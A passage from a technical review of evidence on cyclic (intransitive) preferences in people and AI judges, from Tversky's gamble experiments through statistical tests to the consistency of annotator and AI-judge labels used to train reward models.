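Butler and Pogrebna also asked the students to rank all three lotteries in a set at once, and the rankings often contradicted the pairwise choices. In the set with the most cycles, students chose Z over Y in 129 of 200 direct comparisons, but in 97 of those cases they placed Y above Z when ranking all three. Pairs taken from a ranking, as in InstructGPT's data set, may therefore differ from the answers the same person would give to direct questions.

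### Differences too small to notice

Transitivity can also fail for ties, even if the options differ on only one attribute. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced semiorders in 1956 to describe people who respond to small differences as if there were none. Tversky gives the example of a car buyer who starts with the basic model for $2,089. An extra $78 for power steering seems negligible, and so do $47 for a radio and $64 for power brakes. After several more extras the price is $2,593, and the buyer may now prefer the basic car, because the extras together aren't worth $504.

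An annotator who may label two clips as equal can get into the same position. Suppose every clip has a true reward, and the annotator notices a difference only if it is larger than some threshold t. A win then means that the rewards differ by more than t, and a tie means that they differ by t or less. For a chain that contains at least one win, with every win pointing the same way, adding up the steps gives

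reward of first clip − reward of last clip > (wins − ties) × t

If there are more wins than ties, the annotator would notice that the first clip is better, so the inferred comparison is right. If the numbers are equal, the first clip is still better, but the annotator might call it a tie. If there are more ties than wins, either clip may be better. Inferring a tie from a chain of ties can also be wrong, because two ties allow a difference of up to 2t, which the annotator would notice.

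LiRE's groups of tied clips have this weakness. If two clips each tied with a third, but one was slightly better than it and the other slightly worse, the training data will label the two as equal even though the annotator would have preferred the better one. Comparing each new clip with the same member of a group would limit the difference within the group to 2t. If new clips could be compared with any member, the difference could grow much larger.

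### From gambles to annotators

Tversky wanted to know whether reliable cycles could be produced at all, and he selected both the gambles and the people for that purpose. He stated that his experiments did not address whether human preferences are transitive in general. The spacing of the gambles also mattered. When he gave 36 other students the preliminary test, 13 showed the pattern he was looking for with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the gaps in the odds, and eight when he reduced the gaps between prizes. Butler and Pogrebna didn't select their participants, but they chose their payoffs with cycles in mind. In a pilot, 19 of 27 people had already cycled on the set that later gave 59%.

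Cycles are rarer without such selection. Birnbaum and Gutierrez gave Tversky's gambles to hundreds of people and found that very few repeated a cyclic pattern, even when the odds appeared only as pie charts. *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) used several sets of gambles with overlapping prizes and odds, so that a person's threshold in one set predicted the cycles in another. Only one of 136 people had cycles in two sets that a single semiorder could explain. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data along with other studies and concluded that unambiguous evidence of cyclic preferences was still lacking.

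Most of these experiments also made it unusually easy to compare options by attribute, since each gamble consisted of a prize and its odds. Tversky expected people to judge each option as a whole when they see options one at a time, and to compare the differences on each attribute when they see attributes one at a time. Sleboda and Sokolowska (2017), in *Measurements of Rationality*, found some evidence that this difference matters. They asked 209 people to choose between apartments described by rent, location and neighborhood, or between options with unnamed attributes, and those who evaluated each option as a whole had highly transitive preferences. An annotator who forms an overall impression of each of two clips may therefore give fewer cyclic answers than these experiments suggest. By the same reasoning, a checklist that has annotators compare two answers on accuracy, then clarity, then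 tone could make cycles more likely.

The options in the gamble experiments always involved a trade-off, since a larger prize came with worse odds. If one option is better than another on every attribute, none of these rules can produce a cycle. Many comparisons in robot training have an option that is better in every way, because a robot that has learned to walk is both faster and steadier than one that keeps falling over. Trade-offs become more common late in training, when all the clips are good and differ mainly in style, so cycles are most likely when the reward model has to distinguish between clips of similar quality.

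Counting cycles in ordinary label data would not settle how common they are. In a complete set of comparisons among an odd number k of items, the share of triples that are cyclic can never exceed

(k + 1) / (4(k − 2))

At most 50% of triples can be cyclic with five items, but only 29% with 21, and the maximum approaches 25% as the number of items grows. Answering by coin toss also makes 25% of triples cyclic on average, so with many items, the share of cyclic triples barely distinguishes a person whose preferences are as cyclic as possible from one who answers at random. Tversky addressed this by using a few well-chosen options and asking about each pair many times.

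## Separating cycles from noise and from changing preferences

People asked about the same pair 20 times, as in Tversky's experiment, often answer differently from one trial to the next. Suppose someone chooses A over B in 13 of 20 trials, B over C in 16 and C over A in 12. The majority choices form a cycle, which could reflect a stable cyclic preference, a fixed ranking with some errors, or a ranking that changed during the experiment. Researchers have proposed several tests to tell these explanations apart, and each depends on an assumption about why the answers vary.

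### Errors around a fixed preference

Tversky assumed that people really prefer whichever option they choose more than half the time, and that their other answers are errors. Under this assumption, a cycle in the majority choices, which violates weak stochastic transitivity, means the person's preferences are cyclic, unless the cycle arose by chance. Chance is a serious worry because someone who is indifferent among five items and chooses at random will produce a cycle 88% of the time. Asking about each pair 21 times instead of once doesn't lower this figure, because the majority on each pair is still equally likely to favor either item.

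A valid test has to compare a person's violations with those that such borderline cases produce, and Tversky used the wrong statistical distribution for that comparison. When Iverson and Falmagne corrected it in 1985, the number of his participants with a significant violation fell from five to one. Regenwetter and colleagues found that few researchers had noticed the correction, counting more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's. A Bayesian reanalysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson in 2005 favored Tversky's conclusion, but none of the models it compared allowed a person's ranking to change.

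Counting cycles can't replace a test of transitivity, because the number of cycles that one reversed pair creates depends on which pair it is. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of someone who ranks the numbers 0 to 101 from highest to lowest, except for one reversed pair. Reversing 0 and 2 creates one cyclic triple, while reversing 0 and 101 creates 100 cyclic triples.

### A ranking that changes between answers

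Regenwetter and colleagues reject weak stochastic transitivity as a test because someone whose ranking merely changes, like the adviser with her three classrooms, can violate it. They test the mixture model instead. With five gambles, the model fits perfectly if a person's choice proportions satisfy all the triangle inequalities. Otherwise, they calculate whether sampling error could explain the violations.

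They first applied it to 107 data sets that pooled the choices of many people. Twelve fell outside the model, four of them significantly at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about four. This is only weak evidence about individuals, because pooling can hide cycles. If half the participants prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half have the opposite cycle, every pair splits evenly and the model fits perfectly.

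Tversky's own data are more informative because each participant can be tested separately. Six of the eight had choice proportions outside the range the model allows, but only one of these violations was statistically significant. In data from other researchers, violations were significant for four of 12 gray jays and none of five people.

Regenwetter and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 18 students whom they had not screened for intransitivity. Each student made 818 choices, including practice and distractor trials, with 20 answers for every pair in three sets of five gambles. The number of students outside the model was as follows:

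| Gambles | Outside the model | Significantly outside |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky's, with prizes in 2007 dollars | 4 of 18 | 1 |
| Cash prizes with equal expected value | 8 of 18 | 1 |
| Gift certificates | 6 of 18 | 0 |

Both significant results came from the same student, and 54 tests at the 5% level could produce two or three by chance. Selecting people by their number of cycles would have picked out others. This student had 29 cyclic triples out of a possible 100 with the first set, while 12 data sets had higher counts, up to 55, without violating the model significantly.

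To check that the test could detect violations, the researchers simulated 1,000 people whose choice probabilities were random and fell outside the model, and the test caught 77% of them. The test is less sensitive to a cycle with frequent errors. If someone has a settled cycle among three options and gets each pair wrong with probability e, the three choice probabilities along the cycle add up to 3(1 − e). A mixture of rankings allows a sum of up to 2, so the test cannot detect the cycle once e reaches one third. At an error rate of 25%, with 20 answers per pair, the sum is expected to exceed 2 by only about 1.5 standard errors.

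Even so, *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments in which the test found intransitive choices. Choices were much more transitive when the display made it easier to evaluate each option as a whole. This supports Tversky's expectation that cycles come from comparing options attribute by attribute.

### Patterns of answers instead of proportions

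The mixture test treats every answer as an independent draw, as if the person picked a new ranking before each question. This is the assumption that Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, rejects. He shows what can go wrong with two imaginary people who each compare A with B, B with C and A with C in 100 blocks of trials:

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
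| Blocks with a transitive pattern | 100 | 0 |
| Blocks with a cyclic pattern | 0 | 100 |
| A chosen over B | 66% | 66% |
| B chosen over C | 67% | 66% |
| A chosen over C | 33% | 34% |

The first person switches between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. The second has a cycle in 66 blocks and the opposite cycle in the other 34. Their choice proportions are almost identical and satisfy the triangle inequality, so both people pass the mixture test. Distinguishing them requires looking at the combination of answers within each block.

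Birnbaum therefore favors what he calls the true-and-error model. It assumes that a person has fixed true preferences within a block, which may be transitive or cyclic and may change between blocks. Each answer can also be wrong, with a probability that depends on the pair. To measure the error rate, the experimenter asks the same question twice in a block. If a person truly prefers X to Y in a share p of blocks and makes an error with probability e, then

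P(choosing X both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(giving two different answers) = 2e(1 − e)

For example, if 18% of repeated questions get two different answers, the error rate is 10%. Once we know the error rates, we can calculate how often each true pattern occurs from the observed frequencies of the eight possible patterns on three pairs.

In another of Birnbaum's invented data sets, a person chooses A over B in 79.5% of 200 blocks, B over C in 60% and A over C in 40.5%. A mixture of transitive rankings could produce a last figure as low as 39.5%, so the data pass the mixture test. But the person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in the same block 71 times, compared with about 55 if the answers were independent. The true-and-error model fits the data almost perfectly if the person has a true cycle in 66% of blocks, a transitive ranking in the rest, and error rates of about 20%,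 but no version of the model with only transitive preferences fits.

Birnbaum also presents evidence that real answers are not independent. When 327 people chose twice between two gambles like Tversky's, 78% made the same choice both times, compared with the 55% that independence predicts. People with different tastes would produce this result even if each person's own answers were independent, so it only undermines tests that pool people. Regenwetter and colleagues' own experiment provides the evidence on individuals. For 15 of its 18 students, two rounds of answers tended to agree less the further apart they were, which suggests that preferences drifted. In an earlier study, a few people consistently followed one ranking for at least two blocks and later consistently followed its exact reverse.

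Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) dispute this evidence in *Reply*, arguing that two tests of independence Birnbaum introduced in 2012 have unknown false-positive rates and give results that do not replicate within the same participant.

The mixture test can also make the opposite error and reject a person who has a fixed ranking but sometimes chooses wrongly. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) describes a person with the ranking ABC who makes errors 5% of the time on A against B and on B against C, but 25% of the time on A against C. The mixture model requires this person to choose A over C at least 90% of the time, but they do so only 75% of the time. Such errors would be odd if A and C differ only in quality, since larger differences are normally easier to judge. They are more plausible if A and C have less in common than A and B or B and C do.

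Despite this dispute over method, Birnbaum agrees with Regenwetter and colleagues that there is little evidence of cyclic preferences. For one triple of gambles from his experiment with Gutierrez, the true-and-error model gave an estimate that 1% of participants had a true cycle. Of the 183 people who answered most consistently, 77% shared one transitive pattern and 9% had its reverse.

One of the 18 students may be an exception. Among four gambles, B, C, D and E, this student chose C over B in 80% of trials, D over C in 85%, E over D in 90%, and B over E in 80%. The whole cycle appeared in 12 of the 20 rounds. If each choice came from an independently drawn transitive ranking, the probability of at least that many cycles would be at most 0.8%, though Birnbaum notes that such a pattern could have appeared in any of five sets of four gambles. Software that inferred E over B from this student's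 first three preferences would be wrong in 80% of trials.

Birnbaum doubts that ignoring small differences in odds, as Tversky proposed, causes such cycles. His main evidence is a pair of choices in which both gambles had the same odds. When the larger prize had a 5% chance, 95% of people preferred a gamble paying $4.25 or $3.25 to one paying $7.25 or $1.25, but only 7% did when the chance was 95%. People who compare gambles one attribute at a time would disregard odds that are the same for both, so they would make the same choice in both cases. He suggests instead that the pie charts showing the odds can look identical when they differ slightly, so people treat the odds as equal.

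### Different models for different people

These tests only check whether choices are transitive. *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways* (Cavagnaro and Davis‐Stober, 2014) examines how each person's choices satisfy or violate transitivity, since one person may have a fixed ranking but make errors, while another's ranking may change. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, the paper's estimates suggest that most people, but not all, satisfy transitivity.

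Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter used this approach in their commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, the brain-scanner experiment by Kalenscher and colleagues. For each participant, they compared four models with an unrestricted model that allows any choice probabilities, using the Bayes factor, the ratio of how well two models predict the data. A stricter model gets a higher Bayes factor when it fits. With five gambles, for example, weak stochastic transitivity permits only 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of majority choices, so a perfect fit gives a Bayes factor of 1,024/120 ≈ 8.5.

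| Best model | Participants |
|---|---|
| Fixed ranking with errors (weak stochastic transitivity) | 8 |
| Mixture of transitive rankings | 6 |
| Mixture of lexicographic semiorders, which can be cyclic | 4 |
| Unrestricted | 3 |
| Not enough evidence | 9 |

The third and fourth rows add up to the seven candidates for cyclic preferences, whereas Kalenscher and colleagues' own index gives 18. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a third analysis, by Ranyard and colleagues (2020), in which a model with cycles was a good fit for 14. All three analyses used the same choices, so the differences come entirely from the methods.

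### Cycles of fast choices

More choice data might not show whether preferences are cyclic. In *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023) study people who choose each option in proportion to the strength of a preference that may be cyclic. They prove that, under one further assumption, this behavior is equivalent to that of a model with only transitive preferences.

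Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore also use response times, which many experiments already record. People tend to answer easy questions quickly and accurately, and close calls more slowly and with more errors, so noise should rarely produce a cycle made up entirely of fast choices.

To make this precise, they give a condition under which a person's answers reveal a true preference for x over y:

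P(x over y) × F_xy(t) ≥ P(y over x) × F_yx(t) for every time t

Here F_xy(t) is the share of the person's choices of x that took no longer than t, and F_yx(t) is the same for choices of y. In practice, one can sort the person's answers for the pair from fastest to slowest and keep a running count of how often each option was chosen. The condition holds if x is never behind. If x wins 12 of 20 trials but y wins the two fastest, x has a majority but starts out behind, so no preference can be inferred with this method.

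The condition works because of how the model links preference to time. On each trial, the person has a momentary strength of preference s, which is positive if x seems better and negative if y does. The true preference is the average of s over trials. The answer depends on the sign of s, and it comes faster the further s is from zero. The average can be written as

average of s = ∫₀^∞ [P(s > z) − P(s < −z)] dz

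For any z, the answers with s above z or below −z are those faster than some time t. If, for every t, x is chosen at least as often as the other option among answers faster than t, the expression in brackets is never negative, and neither is the average. If x is chosen more often for some t, the average is positive, so the person truly prefers x. The argument requires no assumption about the shape of the noise.

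It also handles changing rankings, provided that stronger preferences lead to faster answers. Suppose the adviser gives her favorite meeting place a score of 2, the next one 1 and the last one 0. She prefers A to B by one point on two days and B to A by two points on the third. She chooses A more often, but she chooses B faster, so A starts behind in the running count and the method reveals no preference. Averaging transitive scores gives transitive scores, so people whose rankings merely change cannot satisfy the condition for every pair in a cycle.

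The choices of two participants in Kalenscher and colleagues' study show how the method works on real data. Both chose among gambles A to E, which ranged from a 29% chance of $500 to a 41% chance of $400.

| Participant | Majority choices | Condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | A over B (55%), B over C (80%), C over A (60%) | Fails for C over A | Cycle may be noise |
| 27 | E over D (65%), D over C (90%), C over E (60%) | Holds for all three | True cycle |

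Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to these data and to an experiment in which Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro had 60 people choose between lotteries, answering each of 20 pairs 48 times. The table gives averages across participants:

| | Davis-Stober data | Kalenscher data |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles that violate weak stochastic transitivity | 20.56% | 15.42% |
| Possible cycles for which the method reveals every preference | 20.82% | 54.25% |
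| Share of these revealed cases that are cyclic | 19.24% | 13.83% |
| Share of weak stochastic transitivity violations that the method confirms | 19.24% | 39.58% |

A simpler calculation, which counts a pair as fast if its average response time is below the participant's median, had attributed far more violations to fast choices (54% and 90%). The full condition is stricter and leaves most violations undecided. In the most common cycles, people accepted a series of small trade-offs and then undid them all in a single choice between distant options, as Tversky's theory predicts.

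Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, whose working paper has circulated since 2022, call their analysis conclusive evidence that cyclic preferences exist. That is too strong, because the theorem applies to a person's exact choice probabilities and response times, which an experiment can only estimate. The researchers check whether the estimated curves cross but don't test whether chance could explain the result. Suppose a person is indifferent between two options and gives 20 random answers at random speeds. Ignoring the researchers' smoothing, one option will stay level or ahead throughout the running count 35% of the time. If this happens on all three pairs of a triple, the "revealed" preferences will be cyclic a quarter of the time. For loops of four and five options, the chances are one eighth and one sixteenth. The reported 14% and 19% fall within this range, so they don't show that cycles are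 more common than they would be by chance among indifferent people.

The evidence on participant 27 is weak for the same reason. Someone indifferent between C and E would choose C at least 12 times out of 20 in a quarter of experiments. The three percentages violate the triangle inequality by 0.15, which is less than one standard error. If the commentary by Brown and colleagues uses the same participant numbers, its Bayes factors favored a mixture of transitive rankings for both 26 and 27.

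The method also depends on speed reflecting strength of preference. If the adviser always answers equally fast because she knows which building is closer, A will be ahead of B at every speed, as will B of C and C of A. The method will then report a true cycle, even though she ranks the places transitively every day.

This assumption is doubtful for chatbot answers, since annotators may spend most of their time reading, and response time was not a useful signal in *ResponseRank*. The method might work better for robot clips, which all last about the same time, but it would require asking the same annotator about the same pairs repeatedly.

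### What SeqRank can take from this evidence

Hwang and colleagues cite Regenwetter and colleagues to support SeqRank's transitivity assumption, but the cited conclusion is weaker than the method needs. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that people's choices are consistent with having some transitive ranking at each moment, and they explicitly allow that ranking to change between answers. SeqRank combines labels given at two different moments. If the ranking has changed in between, the inferred comparison may be wrong at both moments.

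Passing the mixture test is neither necessary nor sufficient for an inference to be reliable. Participant 26's choice proportions pass the test because they satisfy the triangle inequality. But this person chose A over B 55% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and A over C only 40% of the time. Software that collected the first two preferences and inferred A over C would contradict 60% of the person's direct choices between A and C. The person with the fixed ranking ABC and occasional errors fails the test, yet the same inference would match 75% of their direct choices.

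Weak stochastic transitivity is more useful for this purpose, although Regenwetter and colleagues have good reasons to reject it as a test of what goes on in someone's mind. It depends only on which answer a person gives more often, whether the variation comes from errors or changing rankings. It held for about four fifths of the possible cycles in the data that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues analyzed, even though the gambles were meant to provoke cycles.

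Birnbaum's objection weakens the statistical test that Hwang and colleagues rely on, but if it is right, SeqRank's inferences are safer. If every answer came from a freshly drawn ranking, labels given seconds apart would be no safer to combine than labels given weeks apart. If preferences stay fixed for a while and then drift, labels from the same few minutes mostly reflect the same ranking. At four seconds per answer, 100 SeqRank labels take less than seven minutes. The students' answers agreed less the further apart in time they were, which is a reason to keep rounds short and not to carry the best clip from one session into the next. However, short rounds don't protect against a settled cycle. The student who chose B over E 80% of the time would have contradicted the inference even if all the labels had come within a minute.

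## How consistent labels on AI outputs are

Reward models learn from annotators' judgments of chatbot answers and robot clips. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the most widely used data sets. Evidence on whether annotators would make the same judgment twice therefore comes from a few small studies.

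### People who judge the same pair twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, picked the same side 68% of the time. This figure comes from only ten people and 75 repeated pairs. For each person, an AI model had selected 15 pairs from 100 candidates, choosing pairs whose two answers differed substantially.

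If all pairs are equally hard, 68% agreement fits a slip rate of 20%, which means that a person gives their usual answer with probability p = 0.8. For any other agreement rate a, the formula is

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The last column of the table shows the effect on inference, assuming the person has a fixed ranking, makes errors at a constant rate, and is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three items.

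| First answer | Same side again | Implied p | Inferred comparison is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 0.71 | 65% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 0.85 | 77% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 0.80 | 73% |

An inferred comparison would be right 73% of the time and a direct label 80% of the time. A fresh label would match the inferred comparison in 64% of cases, slightly below the 68% in which it would match an earlier direct label. The loss of accuracy from inference disappears if errors become rarer as the gap in quality grows, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. But if people's answers vary because their rankings change, and they prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.8 each, the probability that they prefer A to C is only guaranteed to be at least 0.6.

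The estimate of 0.8 is rough. With 75 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for agreement runs from about 57% to 79%, which corresponds to p from 0.69 to 0.88. Having only ten participants adds to the uncertainty. The estimate may also be too low, because participants could answer "about the same" and some of the 24 mismatches may be ties. If ties were as common the second time as in the study's main data (18%), people who stated a preference both times would have agreed with themselves 83% of the time, and p would be about 0.9.

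However, 0.8 is the highest average p that fits 68% agreement, and the average is lower if some pairs are harder than others. People who had a firm preference on 36% of pairs and tossed a coin on the rest would also agree with themselves 68% of the time, but their average p would be only 0.68. The gap between "slightly" and "much" suggests that pairs do differ in difficulty, although the samples are small. The researchers tested their reward model only on pairs where the person had called one answer much better. Software that infers labels could likewise build chains only from strong preferences.

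Ghafouri and colleagues found similar instability in scores. They searched two data sets for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which contains scores for chatbot answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, they differed by that much in 35.7% of 673 pairs, though the items there were less alike. One PRISM annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Some of this instability would not affect comparisons, because a person who becomes stricter over time may lower all their scores and still prefer the same answers.

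The researchers classified 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given identical items very different scores. In 25 cases, they judged that the person had no real preference, as with the greeting. In 14, they judged that the person had constructed a preference on the spot from whatever aspect came to mind. Constructed preferences are the greater problem for inference because the two labels in a chain may rest on different aspects. An arbitrary label often does no harm. If someone has no preference between A and B but prefers B to C, they will normally prefer A to C as well, whichever way they labeled the first pair. The inference is no better than chance only when both labels are arbitrary.

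### Agreement between annotators

Liu and colleagues, who developed REPAIR, report that two annotators typically agree on 60% to 80% of pairs in preference data sets. Much of the disagreement could come from inconsistent answers rather than differences in taste. Two people with identical preferences who each give their usual answer with probability 0.8 would agree on only 68% of pairs. To separate the two causes, researchers need to know how often each annotator gives the same answer when shown the same pair again.

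*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured how consistent annotators were with themselves and with each other, although they rated how similar two AI answers were, not which was better. Each annotator's ratings were stable when they saw the same pair again after a substantial delay, with the answers in reverse order. Agreement between annotators was much weaker. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The annotators seem to have applied their own standards consistently, but their standards differed.

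The same can happen with preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each annotator may still give the same answer every time a question is repeated. Chaining labels within either annotator's data would then be safe, but a chain that combined both annotators' labels would mix different criteria.

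Few studies publish enough data to measure how often individuals disagree. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three people judged the same 150 pairs of answers. Their totals imply that two of them disagreed on at least 19 pairs. The true number is probably much higher, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

Pooled results can look far more reliable than the individual labels behind them. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers. When the researchers repeatedly split the labels into random halves and estimated preferences from each half, the reliability was 0.97 or higher. Individuals can still disagree often when reliability is this high. If 65% of people prefer A to B, two random people agree only 54.5% of the time, but a majority of 101 people will favor A 99.9% of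 the time. High split-half reliability therefore supports inferring labels from majority preferences, but not from two individual labels.

### Cycles in human labels

Measuring cycles directly requires the same person to label all three pairs in a triple. Little data of this kind has been published for AI outputs, though some human preference data sets are very large. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to questions. At least 95% of them come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than another but has a higher score. Because these labels follow scores, they can't form a cycle, whatever the voters' preferences are.

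Liu and colleagues tested REPAIR on summary comparisons from annotators who judged pairs directly. Of the sets of five summaries that the researchers sampled, 98.4% contained no cycle. This figure overstates the annotators' consistency. Five summaries form ten pairs, but the data contain only 6.3 comparisons per prompt on average, so many possible cycles were missing at least one label.

The data were still dense enough to reveal errors. When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels at random, the share of sets with a cycle rose from 1.6% to 12.4%. If cycles increase roughly in proportion to errors, an error rate of 1% to 2% would produce about as many cycles as the original labels contained. The repeated judgments of chatbot answers suggest a much higher error rate of 20%. Annotators who compare several summaries of one text may remember their earlier answers and avoid contradicting themselves.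 Their labels would then contain few cycles even if they would judge differently on another day.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes using cycles to measure an annotator's consistency without asking any question twice. The result has to be compared with chance. Random answers produce cycles in 25% of triples when ties are not allowed. If ties are allowed and all answers are equally likely, only 13 of the 27 possible patterns are transitive, so random answers violate transitivity in 52% of triples. Violation rates from data with and without ties are therefore not comparable.

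Amidei considers the method unsuitable for forced choices because chance alone makes 75% of triples transitive. But if an annotator has a fixed ranking and a constant error rate e, cycles and repeated questions both measure e. The cycle rate, e(1 − e), is then exactly half the rate of changed answers, 2e(1 − e). For people who change 32% of their answers, noise alone predicts cycles in 16% of triples. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the cycle rate is less than half the rate of changed answers. In the earlier example with 11.25% cyclic triples, people would change 31% of their answers on average. A cycle rate well above half the rate of changed answers would need another explanation, such as changing rankings, pairs that are hard to compare, or cyclic preferences. This would be a simple test for a data set with both repeated pairs and complete triples.

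The best data on individuals come from photographs. Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, showed people all 21 pairs of seven photos and asked which photo in each pair evoked more positive feelings. When the photos were very different, ranging from a lake to a boy holding a gun, 2.8% of triples were cyclic among 25 people, and none were cyclic in a second group of 16. With more similar photos, the rate was 4.4% among 48 people. An error rate of just under 5% would explain even the 4.4% figure. But people gave all their answers in one sitting, and it is easier to form a feeling about a photo than to judge two long texts.

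Search results are closer to chatbot answers. Hui and Berberich's *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* reports that transitivity held in at least 96% of cases when one document was strictly preferred to another. But the study combined several workers' judgments for each pair, which removes many individual errors. Amidei notes that the same study did not find transitivity when workers could declare ties, and suggests that the different chance levels may explain the contrast.

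None of these studies measures how often individuals give cyclic labels on AI outputs when they judge overall quality, as annotators for reward models often do. Amidei warns that transitivity is a poor test of consistency for such broad criteria, because a person may judge one pair by grammar and the next by fluency. The cycle rate is therefore less useful for grading annotators, but it matters more for inference, because an inferred comparison is wrong whether the annotator made a mistake or changed criteria. The designers' original answers in *TASTE*, before the researchers converted them into rankings, could provide some of the missing data.

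### Cycles from AI judges

AI models now supply many of the labels, and they can judge every pair in a triple at little cost. Jahan and colleagues tested three models on long answers, though none of the three is still among the strongest. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of Llama 3 on UltraFeedback, a data set of chatbot answers. They also name HelpSteer2 as a test set but give no figures for it.

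| Study | Judge | Transitivity violations |
|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 7.6% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 10.8% |

Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as testable only if the first two judgments form a chain. Their rates are therefore best read as the share of inferred comparisons that the judge's direct answer would contradict. Coin tosses would give a rate of 50%. On that reading, cycles make up only about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples.

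Noise could easily produce rates like these in human labels, but it is a less convincing explanation for AI judges. Jahan and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from their answers, and took the majority of three answers for each pair. The remaining contradictions would therefore probably recur if the models were asked again. For software that infers labels, a mistake the judge always repeats has the same effect as a settled cyclic preference.

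A low cycle rate can also be misleading. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the small model Mistral-7B produced no cycle in 95.1% of sets of five summaries, but it picked the same summary in only 59.9% of pairs when they swapped the order of the two. A judge that always picks the summary it sees first would never produce a cycle if every pair followed the order of one fixed list. Tripathi and colleagues varied the order to limit this problem.

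Written reasoning made the judges less transitive. For Gemma-2-9B, the share of five-summary sets without a cycle fell from 94.8% to 74.0% when the model reasoned before answering. Liu and colleagues suspect that reasoning introduces different standards for different pairs, as when a person might judge one pair on grammar and another on fluency. The tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect may differ for current ones.

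AI judges also rarely declare ties. When Tripathi and colleagues gave four models pairs of answers that followed instructions equally well, the models called only 2% to 7% of the pairs equal. When the same models scored each answer separately, the two scores matched for 85% to 93% of the pairs. Many direct comparisons by AI judges therefore record a preference even though both answers meet the criterion equally well.

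Estimating a person's choice probabilities requires asking them the same question many times, but an open-weight model's probabilities can be read directly from its output. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober read these probabilities for 20 models choosing between gambles, including Tversky's, and found substantial violations of transitivity in many of the models (*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, 2026). According to Chawla, Thompson and Young (*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, 2026), Xu and colleagues showed in 2025 that cycles in AI judgments can also make a ranking of chatbots depend on which one is used as the baseline.

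### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that many of these cycles arise because a model contains several transitive rankings. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from four sets of 50 items: jokes, people in moral dilemmas, US cities and radioactive isotopes. The models had to say, for example, which joke was funnier or which city had more people. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings.

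The researchers first tested whether one noisy ranking could explain the answers. If it could, the choices should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity apart from sampling error. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the violations were too large to be sampling error, and they remained significant when the wording and order were fixed. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Violations of strong stochastic transitivity need not be cycles, however, and the snack choices violated it without forming one.

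The alternative model is a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings with some added randomness:

P(i over j) = Σ π_k × [α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) × σ(r_ik − r_jk)]

For each answer, the judge draws ranking k with probability π_k. It then picks at random with probability α_k and otherwise uses the Bradley–Terry rule with that ranking's rewards. To check that the extra rankings were not just fitting noise, the researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and isotopes.

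The additional rankings can reflect persistent errors about particular items, which the researchers call structured confusion, rather than different values. On city sizes, where there is a correct answer, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver 41st in its main ranking but third in two others, which together accounted for 41% of its choices. Triples that included Denver violated the strong condition 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% on average.

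The evidence for multiple rankings is good but not uniform. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture effectively needed only one ranking, so any violations there must have another cause. Some of the highest estimates are close to five, the maximum the method allowed, and in simulations the method was less accurate with that many rankings. The items were also not AI outputs, so the number of rankings behind judgments of chatbot answers may differ.

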